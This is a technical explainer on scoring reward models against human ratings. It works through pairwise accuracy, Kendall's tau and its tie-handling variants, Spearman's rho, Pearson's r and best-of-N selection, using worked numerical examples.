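# Scoring reward models against human ratings: pairwise accuracy, rank correlation and best-of-N selection

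## What a reward model is compared with, and for what purpose

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another, called the response. Most prompts allow many responses of differing quality, and for many prompts no program can check which response is best. A reward model is a second model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, meant to reflect human judgement of its quality. Developers use these scores to choose among several responses, to filter training data, and to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

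A reward model scores the responses of a language model called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a model that receives a prompt and produces a probability distribution over responses. A policy trained on scores that differ from human judgement will learn those differences, so developers want to measure how well the scores agree with human ratings before training. The right measure depends on the form of the ratings and on what the developers want the scores for.

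### How preference pairs become a score

Training usually starts from preference pairs: a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one a person preferred. Most developers fit the reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to the matching of players in games. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

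P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The further a's score is above b's, the more likely a person is to prefer a. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a's score is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher. For each pair, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

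*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into a single number. Generative reward models first write a critique of the response and then derive a score from that critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers the training of both kinds. Both produce a number for each response, so the same measures of agreement apply.

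The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt, say 5 for one prompt and −2 for the next, leaves the predicted preferences the same. The training pairs therefore don't determine each prompt's zero point, and a response that scores 2.1 is not necessarily better than a response to another prompt that scores 0.4. Because one network scores all the prompts, the zero points may still carry some information about quality, but the loss doesn't require it.

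### Three forms of human rating

Suppose a language model has produced four responses, a to d, to a request to rewrite an email. The simplest task for a rater is to choose between two of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 such choices by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert gives two examples, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no middle and so forces the rater to favor one response.

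When a rater chooses between two responses, a and b, the result is one ranked pair. With many such pairs, we can compute pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the human ratings. But if the same prompt has two more responses, c and d, the choice between a and b tells us nothing about how they rank, so we can't tell whether the reward model would have picked the best of the four.

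A ranking of several responses provides many comparisons at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, InstructGPT, had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. From a ranking one can compute pairwise accuracy, as well as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, which measure how closely two orderings match. One can also check whether the model gives its highest score to the response the rater put first. The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence, so 36 of them deserve less weight than 36 separate votes on different prompts. The InstructGPT team found the pairs so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them into one dataset as separate examples.

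Some researchers ask raters only to pick the best response in a group. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) lists this format alongside rankings and pairwise choices. Picking the best of four responses gives three pairs, each comparing the winner with one of the others. These pairs are enough to test whether a reward model picks the best response, but not how it ranks the other three.

With absolute scores, the rater grades each response by itself. InstructGPT's raters graded overall quality from 1 to 7. If the four emails receive 6, 5, 4 and 2, the grades give a ranking, and so six pairs. They also show how far apart the responses are, so one can compute how much quality is lost when the wrong response is selected. *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses such gaps in training its reward model and sets the gap to zero for datasets that hold only rankings. Grades can also be averaged over many prompts. But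 they produce ties, since a seven-point scale has few steps, and they depend on raters using the scale in the same way.

One can turn grades into rankings and rankings into pairs, but not the reverse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) relies on this when it tests LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess responses. Some of the judges give scores, some give rankings and some compare two responses directly, and the paper converts all of these into pairwise preferences before computing accuracy. However, the order a, b, c, d does not show that the last email was much worse than the other three, or whether any of them was good. As Lambert points out, the chosen response in a preference pair is only better than its alternatives, and all the responses may be wrong.

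### The table of scores

Lambert arranges a reward model's scores in a matrix, with one row for each prompt and one column for each sampled response. Measuring agreement requires both a human score and a model score in each cell. In the invented example below, each cell lists the human score first, on a scale from 1 to 7, then the model score.

| Prompt | Response a | Response b | Response c | Response d |
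|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert a recipe from cups to grams | 7 / 2.9 | 5 / 1.8 | 3 / 0.7 | 1 / −0.6 |
| 2. Rewrite an email politely | 6 / 1.1 | 5 / 1.6 | 4 / 0.2 | 2 / −0.4 |
| 3. Prove an inequality | 3 / −1.2 | 2 / −0.9 | 2 / −1.6 | 1 / −0.5 |

The human and model scores are on unrelated scales, so a human 7 beside a model 2.9 shows neither agreement nor disagreement. Agreement can be judged only by comparing how the two sets of scores order or space the same responses. For the recipe, the orders match. For the email, the model scores reverse the top two responses. For the proof, the human scores tie b and c, and the response that people rated worst has the highest model score. The responses are lettered from best to worst by human score, so response a to the recipe and response a to the email need not come from the same source. The example treats each human score as settled, though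 real raters often disagree.

### Selecting, training and ranking

Best-of-N selection means sampling N responses to one prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change. For the email, selection keeps response b, because 1.6 is the largest model score in the row. Adding 10 to every model score in that row would not change the choice. The scores for the recipe and the proof don't affect it either, because selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Only the order of the scores within the row matters. Sun and Shen conclude more generally that a reward model need only preserve the correct order, which any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. Some ordering errors also leave the choice unchanged. If the model scores of c and d were swapped, pairwise accuracy would fall, but selection would still keep b.

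Some procedures compare scores across prompts. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the language model on high-scoring responses, choosing either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. Lambert gives an example of the second method with five prompts and four responses to each, where the five highest scores include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 1 to every score for the fifth prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry training loss unchanged, but four of the five selected responses then come from that prompt. Developers who use this second method therefore need evidence that the scores agree with human judgement between prompts as well as within them.

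When a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between model scores matters as well as their order. The algorithm raises the average model score of the policy's responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the policy's starting point. Every sampled response can affect the adjustment, including those that best-of-N selection would discard. Dividing every model score in the table by 100 would leave all the order-based measures unchanged but make the reward tiny relative to the penalty. Razin and colleagues therefore consider reward variance, the spread of scores across the responses the policy is likely to produce, and normalise the scores in their experiments so that a change of scale does not count as better separation. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt is still harmless because it leaves the best attainable policy unchanged, as *Direct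 Preference Optimization* proves.

Agreement also depends on which models wrote the responses in the table. During RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on very different responses or prompts may be misleading. A reward model can agree well with human ratings on responses from 20 assorted language models because some of those models are plainly weaker than others, but the policy's own responses may be much harder to tell apart.

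To rank whole systems, one gives each language model a column of the table for its responses to all the prompts, then compares column averages or counts wins. Frick and colleagues use the same Chatbot Arena votes for both purposes. They compute pairwise accuracy on individual votes, and they also correlate each reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the ranking from human votes. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) likewise separates instance-level evaluation, which concerns single responses, from system-level evaluation. The system level has far fewer items to compare. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), each LLM judge decides 4,000 comparisons, but the nine systems form only 36 pairs.

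A reward model that is poor at choosing between two responses can still rank two systems correctly, because random errors tend to average out over many prompts. Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model has a 60% chance of ordering each pair correctly, independently of the others. A's expected number of wins is 0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 300 = 540, so the reward model will almost always rank A above B.

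A reward model can order most pairs of responses correctly and still rank two systems wrongly if its errors favour one of them. Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 520 of 1,000 prompts. The reward model orders 90% of the pairs correctly, but all 100 errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer responses and the model overrates length. The model then scores A higher on only 420 prompts, so it ranks B first. Agreement on individual pairs and agreement on the ranking of systems therefore cannot substitute for each other.

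### Labels that do not come from human raters

Human ratings cost money and time, and many benchmarks use a substitute, such as verified correctness. Frick and colleagues built a second dataset of 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, taken from tests of mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following, and labelled each response right or wrong using the tests' own checks. To link these labels to human preferences, they explicitly assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), JudgeBench contains 620 response pairs whose labels are also based on objective correctness.

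Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the reward model one correct and three incorrect responses for most prompts. They argue that preferences, whether of people or of language models, are subjective, and that their benchmark is meant to measure skills. That aim is reasonable, but the labels then have only two levels. If 12 of 32 responses are correct, 12 × 20 = 240 of the 496 possible pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response. The other 256 pairs have no labelled order, although a reader might well prefer a clear correct solution to a rambling correct one.

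The other common substitute is the judgement of a language model, often one stronger than the models being tested. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for systems that carry out tasks in several steps, has three LLM judges grade each attempt from 1 to 5, takes the median and turns the grades into preference pairs. Two human annotators then make their own choices on a sample of the pairs. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) derives its preferences between long research reports mainly from the scores of two language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini. It acknowledges that this may be circular, since an evaluated model may do well because it shares the habits of the judge that made the labels. To address this, it excludes both judges from the set of evaluated models and has people verify the labels.

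A dataset's name does not always reveal what kind of labels it contains. *JudgeProfile* (2026) classifies the Chatbot Arena votes as human preference, but the labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench as supplied by the benchmark. A reward model that scores well on JudgeBench can tell right answers from wrong ones on that benchmark's questions. Claiming that it also agrees with human judgement requires separate evidence that people shown the same responses would prefer the ones labelled as better.

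## Computing pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho for one prompt

The polite email in the table of scores has four responses, a to d, with human scores 6, 5, 4 and 2 and model scores 1.1, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.4. Four responses form six pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the response with the higher human score also has the higher model score. People rated a above b, but b has the higher model score, so this pair is discordant. The other five pairs are concordant, so pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

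In general, if C of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs are concordant and D are discordant,

accuracy = C / (C + D)

This formula, like the others in this section, assumes that no two responses share a human score or a model score. Ties need extra rules, which the next section covers.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau uses the same two counts but subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones:

tau = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

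For the email, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when the model orders every pair as people do, −1 when it reverses every pair, and 0 on average for random scores.

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant. The share of discordant pairs is then 1 − accuracy, so

tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 0.8 always means a tau of 0.6, and whichever of two reward models has the higher accuracy on a prompt also has the higher tau, so reporting both adds no information. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to evaluate automatic scores for machine translation, recommends accuracy because it can be read as the proportion of correctly ordered pairs. Tau is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly, but people easily mistake a tau of 0.6 for 60% correct.

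Published figures can differ slightly from the formula. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods for turning crowdworkers' pairwise choices into scores. In one dataset, of 9,150 face photographs, workers judged which of two people was older. The best method orders 79.21% of pairs correctly by true age, which implies a tau of 0.584, but the reported tau is 0.580. On 472 reading passages ranked by difficulty, the same method has an accuracy of 69.59%, which implies a tau of 0.392, but the reported tau is 0.370. Ties probably explain the gaps, because the paper's accuracy leaves out pairs with equal true values, such as two people of the same age, while its tau divides by all pairs.

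### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho compares positions in the two rankings. Rank the responses by human score and again by model score, take the difference d between the two ranks of each response, square the differences and add them up. Then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N(N² − 1))

For the email, the human ranks of responses a to d are 4, 3, 2 and 1, with 4 the best, and the model ranks are 3, 4, 2 and 1. The ranks differ by one for a and for b, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Like tau, rho runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for random scores.

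Rho squares the rank differences, so one response that is two places off lowers rho as much as four responses that are one place off. The table shows how rho and tau differ as a result, using four invented reward models, P to S, that each rank the same five responses. The best rank is 5.

| Human rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Accuracy | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks from P | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
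| Ranks from Q | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ranks from R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ranks from S | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

P and Q each get two of the ten pairs wrong, so their accuracy and tau are equal. P swaps two sets of neighbours, which puts four responses one place off, so its squared rank differences add up to 4. Q moves the middle response to the top and pushes two better ones down a place. Its squared rank differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so its rho is lower than P's.

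When there are no ties, rho can also be computed as a form of tau that counts a mistake more heavily the further apart people ranked the two responses. Each pair's weight is the difference between the two responses' human ranks, so neighbours get 1 and the best and worst of five get 4. The weights of the ten pairs add up to 20. Q's discordant pairs have weights 1 and 2, so the weighted share of correct pairs is 17/20, or 0.85, and Q's rho is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7. P's two discordant pairs have weight 1 each, which gives 18/20 and a rho of 0.8.

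Neither weighting depends on where in the ranking a mistake falls. R swaps the two best responses and S swaps the two worst, but they score the same on all three metrics. In best-of-N selection, R would keep the second-best response and S the best one. P would also keep the best response, although its accuracy, tau and rho are all lower than R's. A developer choosing a reward model for selection could therefore choose wrongly with any of these metrics, and also needs top-1 accuracy, which checks only the response with the highest model score.

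### Pearson's r and the size of score gaps

Accuracy, tau and rho use only the order of the scores. If the model scores a good response 0.01 above a bad one, the pair counts as fully correct, although under the Bradley-Terry formula that gap means a preference probability of just over 50%. The size of the gap between human ratings doesn't matter either. Swapping responses that people rated 6 and 5 lowers each metric as much as swapping responses that they rated 6 and 2, if no other response's rating falls between the two.

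Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. Write h and m for the human and model scores of a response, and take each score's distance from its average over the responses to the prompt. Then

r = sum of (h − mean h)(m − mean m) / √(sum of (h − mean h)² × sum of (m − mean m)²)

For the email, Pearson's r is 0.87. It would be 1 only if a plot of human scores against model scores formed a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks. Dividing every model score by 100 leaves Pearson's r unchanged too, because r depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

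Pearson's r can be low even when the order is perfect. If people score five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 10, accuracy, tau and rho are all 1, but r is 0.75. Best-of-N selection with this model would still pick the highest-rated of these responses. Deutsch and colleagues show the same contrast with invented translation scores. Pearson's r is higher for a noisy metric that follows a straight line overall, tau is higher for a metric with perfect order along a curve, and rho lies between them. They recommend reporting both Pearson's r and tau when spacing and order both matter.

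The opposite failure is more worrying, because one extreme response can produce a high r. When Deutsch and colleagues add an extreme point to their noisy example, r rises to 0.99 while tau is 0.82. Now suppose a reward model scores five responses, the last of which broke off after a few words. The human scores, averaged over many raters, are 6.3, 6.2, 6.1, 6.0 and 1.0, and the model's scores are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and −4.0. The model puts the broken response last but reverses the order of the other four. Pearson's r is above 0.99, although accuracy is 0.4, tau is −0.2 and rho is 0.

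The ranking of scoring methods also depends on the coefficient used. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* when they ranked 32 automatic metrics for generated text by their correlation with human scores. Their datasets covered summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text generated from data. To see which coefficient distinguished metrics best, they ran a significance test on every pair of metrics and averaged the p-values. Pearson's r did best, followed by rho and then tau. Pearson's r also ranked the metrics most consistently across random halves of the data, again followed by rho and then tau.

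Pearson's r is worth computing when graded human scores are available, because it uses the gaps between scores as well as their order. However, a difference between reward models that it detects consistently may not be the relevant one. If every prompt has one broken response, Pearson's r will consistently favour reward models that detect broken responses, and may depend little on how they order the rest.

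### Weighting pairs by the human score gap

Another way to take gaps into account is to weight each pair by the difference between its two true scores, as Shejole and colleagues do. Weighted accuracy is then the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs.

For the email, the gaps are 1 (a and b), 2 (a and c), 4 (a and d), 1 (b and c), 3 (b and d) and 2 (c and d). They add up to 13. The only discordant pair, a and b, has a gap of 1, so weighted accuracy is 12/13, or 0.92. Plain accuracy is 0.83. If the human scores were evenly spaced, the weights would be proportional to those in the pair version of rho, and weighted accuracy would equal (rho + 1)/2.

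Weighting raises the best method's accuracy on the face photographs from 79.21% to 87.36%. The misordered pairs are 21% of all pairs but have only 13% of the total weight, so their average age gap is a little over half that of the correctly ordered pairs. The method's mistakes are therefore mostly about people of similar age, which plain accuracy can't show. Weighting hardly changes how the eight methods rank, though. They keep their order on the photographs, and on the reading passages one method moves from fourth to second, by margins of about a tenth of a percentage point.

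The main drawback of weighted accuracy is that it needs graded human scores, so rankings and pairwise choices are not enough. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) likewise lists Pearson's r as requiring absolute scores, which may be unavailable in practice. The weights also assume that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the rating scale. If raters give a 1 to anything with a factual error and use 5 to 7 for differences of style, the gap between 1 and 5 partly reflects how they use the scale.

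Shejole and colleagues note a drawback of weighted accuracy, which is that it also depends on the spread of human scores. In the example with the broken response, the gaps total 20.6 for the four pairs that include it and 1.0 for the six pairs among the good responses. Weighted accuracy is therefore 20.6/21.6, or 0.95, even though the model ordered all six of those good pairs wrongly. If gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 are no larger than the disagreement between raters, 0.95 is a fair summary and the plain accuracy of 0.4 is too low. But if the policy seldom produces broken responses, the reward model will mostly be comparing good ones, and 0.95 barely reflects its errors on those pairs.

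Weighting also doesn't correct for where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Suppose another reward model orders the emails correctly except that it swaps c and d. That pair has a gap of 2, so weighted accuracy is 11/13, or 0.85. This is lower than the original reward model's 0.92, even though the new model selects the best email, a, and the original selects b.

### Comparing figures on different scales

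An accuracy of 0.67, a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.48 can all describe the same reward model. To see why, assume that the human and model scores are jointly normal with correlation r, which means that each follows a bell curve and the relation between them is linear with random scatter. Take two responses and subtract the scores of one from the scores of the other. The human difference and the model difference are then also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The pair is concordant if both differences have the same sign. This happens half the time when r is 0 and always when r is 1, and in general

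accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. Since tau is 2 × accuracy − 1,

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For rho, the corresponding value with a large number of responses is

rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)

Expected accuracy and tau do not depend on the number of responses, N, but rho is lower on average when N is small. Its expected value is 6/(π(N + 1)) × (arcsin(r) + (N − 2) × arcsin(r/2)). With two responses, this equals the expected tau, because rho and tau are then either both 1 or both −1.

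| Pearson's r | Accuracy | Tau | Rho, 5 responses | Rho, many responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If one team reports an accuracy of 0.70 for its reward model and another reports a rho of 0.55 over many responses, the two results are nearly equal, even though the first figure looks much better. The accuracy corresponds to an r of 0.59 and the rho to an r of 0.57. A rho measured on five responses per prompt also isn't directly comparable with one measured on fifty, even if the reward model and the kind of responses are the same.

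The arcsine formula also shows how much noise a given accuracy implies. Wen and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They compute accuracy by evaluating an integral numerically, but the arcsine formula gives the same answer directly. Here r is the standard deviation of quality divided by that of the model score. If the noise has the same standard deviation as quality, r is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.75, so a reward model that orders three pairs in four correctly may have scores in which half the variance is noise. Accuracy falls to 0.65 if the noise's standard deviation is twice that of quality, and rises to 0.85 if it is half.

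These conversions are only rough for real ratings, which often bunch at the top of a short scale or include a few complete failures. In the earlier example with the broken response, r was above 0.99, which converts to an accuracy of about 0.97, but the actual accuracy was 0.4. If the original scores are available, computing the same metric for both reward models is better than converting.

### Three to five responses per prompt

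With few responses, each metric can take only a few values. Three responses form three pairs, so accuracy can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and swapping two adjacent responses in a perfect ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.33 and rho from 1 to 0.5. With five responses, the same swap lowers tau to 0.8 and rho to 0.9. The table gives the number of possible values and how far tau and rho vary around zero when the model's scores are random.

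| Responses | Pairs | Possible values of accuracy or tau | Possible values of rho | Chance of a perfect order | Standard deviation of tau | Standard deviation of rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 6 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 1 in 24 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 1 in 120 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The figures for rho follow from *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), which shows that the variance of rho is 1/(N − 1) for normal scores with no correlation. With five responses, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Rho can take more values than tau, but this doesn't make it more reliable on one prompt.

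Good agreement on a single prompt can easily be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five responses, 14 have at most two discordant pairs, so random scores give a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Neither P nor Q in the earlier example had a tau above 0.6. With three responses, random scores give a positive tau half the time.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the prompts are independent, the standard deviation of the average is the value in the table divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For random scores on 100 prompts with five responses each, the average tau has a standard deviation of 0.04, so an average of 0.05 could plausibly arise by chance but 0.2 would be very unlikely to. With only two responses per prompt, every tau is 1 or −1, and the standard deviation of the average over 100 prompts is 0.1.

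## Counting ties in the human ratings and in the model's scores

Suppose that, among pairs in which people rated one response higher, a model gives equal scores to 60% and orders 70% of the rest correctly. Out of every 100 such pairs, it gets 28 right and 12 wrong, and ties 60. Its pairwise accuracy is 0.70 if we drop the ties, 0.58 if each tie counts as half a correct pair, and 0.28 if ties count as errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) describes an LLM judge that tied about two-thirds of the pairs. Its agreement was 67.6% with ties dropped and 55.2% with each tie counted as half.

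Half credit is the average result of guessing at random. If a developer broke all 60 ties at random, about 30 would come out right, and the accuracy would be about 0.58 under any of the three rules. Adding a little random noise to the scores would therefore raise the accuracy from 0.28 to about 0.58 if ties count as errors, and lower it from 0.70 to about 0.58 if we drop them, even though the noise adds no information. Under the half-credit rule, the noise would not change the accuracy on average.

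### Where ties come from

With ties, each pair of responses belongs to one of five groups. C and D are still the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, which now include only pairs that are tied in neither the human ratings nor the model's scores. H is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, M the number tied only in the model's scores, and B the number tied in both. In the earlier inequality proof example, people gave both b and c a 2, while the model scored them −0.9 and −1.6, so this pair counts towards H. If the model had scored both −0.9, the pair would count towards B.

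Some human ties occur because the rating scale is coarse. If raters give half the responses a 5 and the other half a 6, about half of all pairs will tie. Other ties occur because the responses are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues use data from the 2022 Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a regular competition for automatic metrics, the programs that score translations. Expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and the human score depends on the number and severity of those errors. For English to German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text tied, and in 40% of all pairs both translations were error-free.

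Deutsch and colleagues trust these ties more than those in earlier WMT data, which crowdworkers rated. They also expect ties to become more common as translation systems improve. A tie vote from a casual user of a chat site is harder to interpret, because the user may have found both responses good, found both bad, or not read them closely.

How often a model's scores tie depends mostly on the kind of model. A reward model that outputs a decimal number rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score. The translation metrics Metric-X and COMET-22, which also output decimals, tied 0.7% and 1.3% of the English-German pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 69.6%, and MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up their weights, tied 71.9%. Rounding can add a few ties because in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 8 and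 16 are 0.0625 apart.

LLM judges often use only a few values. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several of them the same rating. Scores can also crowd at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two judges from the GPT-OSS family used much of the scale, but two Qwen judges gave mostly scores near 10. Each Qwen judge also scored 53% of the wrong solutions above its own average for the same problem, so the high scores were not limited to correct solutions, which might deserve to tie.

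Averaging repeated ratings removes many exact ties. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times per solution, and an average of 64 whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can take 577 different values. But if nearly all the ratings are 10, the averages will still be close together, and their order may be mostly noise.

### Versions of Kendall's tau

Each of the three rules for the model's ties has a matching version of tau, equal to 2 × accuracy − 1. The WMT competition has used all three versions, and they all leave out pairs that people rated equally.

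| Model's ties | Accuracy | Tau | Accuracy and tau in the 60% example | WMT years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | C / (C + D) | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.70, 0.40 | 2013 |
| Count half | (C + M/2) / (C + D + M) | (C − D) / (C + D + M) | 0.58, 0.16 | 2014–2016 |
| Count as errors | C / (C + D + M) | (C − D − M) / (C + D + M) | 0.28, −0.44 | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |

Counting ties as errors had a large effect on the 2022 data. MaTESe's tau for English to German was −0.459 under this rule, which suggests that it ranked translations backwards. When Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random, tau rose to about 0.15. The same change added only about 0.005 to COMET-22's tau, because it had few ties.

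Statisticians' standard versions of tau are more general:

tau-a = (C − D) / (C + D + H + M + B)

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H) × (C + D + M))

tau-c = (C − D) / (N² × (k − 1) / (2k))

Tau-a divides by all pairs, so any tie keeps it below 1, even if the model's scores are identical to the human ones. Tau-b, which WMT used in 2021 and 2022, corrects for this. The first bracket in its formula is the number of pairs the model scores differently, and the second is the number people rate differently. If the model and the people tie the same pairs and order the rest the same way, tau-b is 1. In the 60% example, it is 0.25.

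In tau-c, N is the number of responses, and k is the number of different values in the human scores or in the model scores, whichever number is smaller. The denominator is the number of untied pairs there would be if the responses were spread evenly over k values. For example, six responses spread evenly over three values form three groups of two, which gives 12 untied pairs.

None of these formulas gives credit for a pair in B, where the model ties two responses that people also tied. Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose tie-aware accuracy:

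tie-aware accuracy = (C + B) / (C + D + H + M + B)

It allows three outcomes for each pair: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are equal. If only the human ratings or only the model's scores are tied, it counts the pair as an error.

### An example with many human ties

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The table compares two metrics from their example, labeled "coarse" and "fine", with a perfect copy of the human scores. The coarse metric ties the four translations that people scored 0 but reverses the order of the top two. The fine metric gives all six translations different scores.

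| | Coarse metric | Fine metric | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| C, D, H, M, B | 8, 1, 0, 0, 6 | 9, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0, 0, 6 |
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tau, all three WMT rules above | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 |

The coarse metric misjudges one pair of the 15 and the fine metric six, but only tie-aware accuracy clearly favours the coarse one. Tau-b rates them almost equal, and every other version of tau favours the fine one. Apart from tau-b, these versions can't even tell the fine metric from the perfect copy. (The tau-c formula printed by Deutsch and colleagues lacks the factor of 2, so their example gives 0.29 and 0.38, but their results on translation data fit the standard formula.)

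Whether the coarse metric is better depends on the use. If higher scores are better, best-of-N selection with the fine metric keeps the best translation, which people rated 2, while the coarse metric keeps the one rated 1. The fine metric also ranks the four worst translations, which people rated equal, but this doesn't affect the selection, so the versions of tau that score the fine metric higher are right for this purpose. In reinforcement learning, that ranking does matter. The fine metric's scores differ by up to 3 among those four translations but by only 1 between the best and the second best, so a policy trained on them would gain more reward by moving between equally rated translations than by moving from the second best to the best.

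### When tau is undefined

If a model gives every response to a prompt the same score, then C, D and H are all 0, and tau-b is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Tau-b is also undefined if people rate all the responses equally, and Spearman's rho and Pearson's r are undefined in both cases. Researchers who average tau-b over prompts usually leave these prompts out, sometimes without noticing. The SciPy library returns "not a number" for them, and the pandas library skips those values by default when computing a mean.

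As a result, a model can improve its average by giving every response the same score on the prompts it handles worst. Suppose we replace each model score in the earlier table for a recipe, an email and a proof with one of three levels: below 0, from 0 to 2, or above 2. All four scores for the proof are below 0, so they become equal and the prompt drops out of the average.

| | Tau-b, original scores | Tau-b, three levels | Tie-aware accuracy, original scores | Tie-aware accuracy, three levels |
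|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Email | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Proof | −0.55 | undefined | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Rounding more than doubles the average tau-b, although it only removes information. Tie-aware accuracy falls because it is always defined, so the proof stays in the average.

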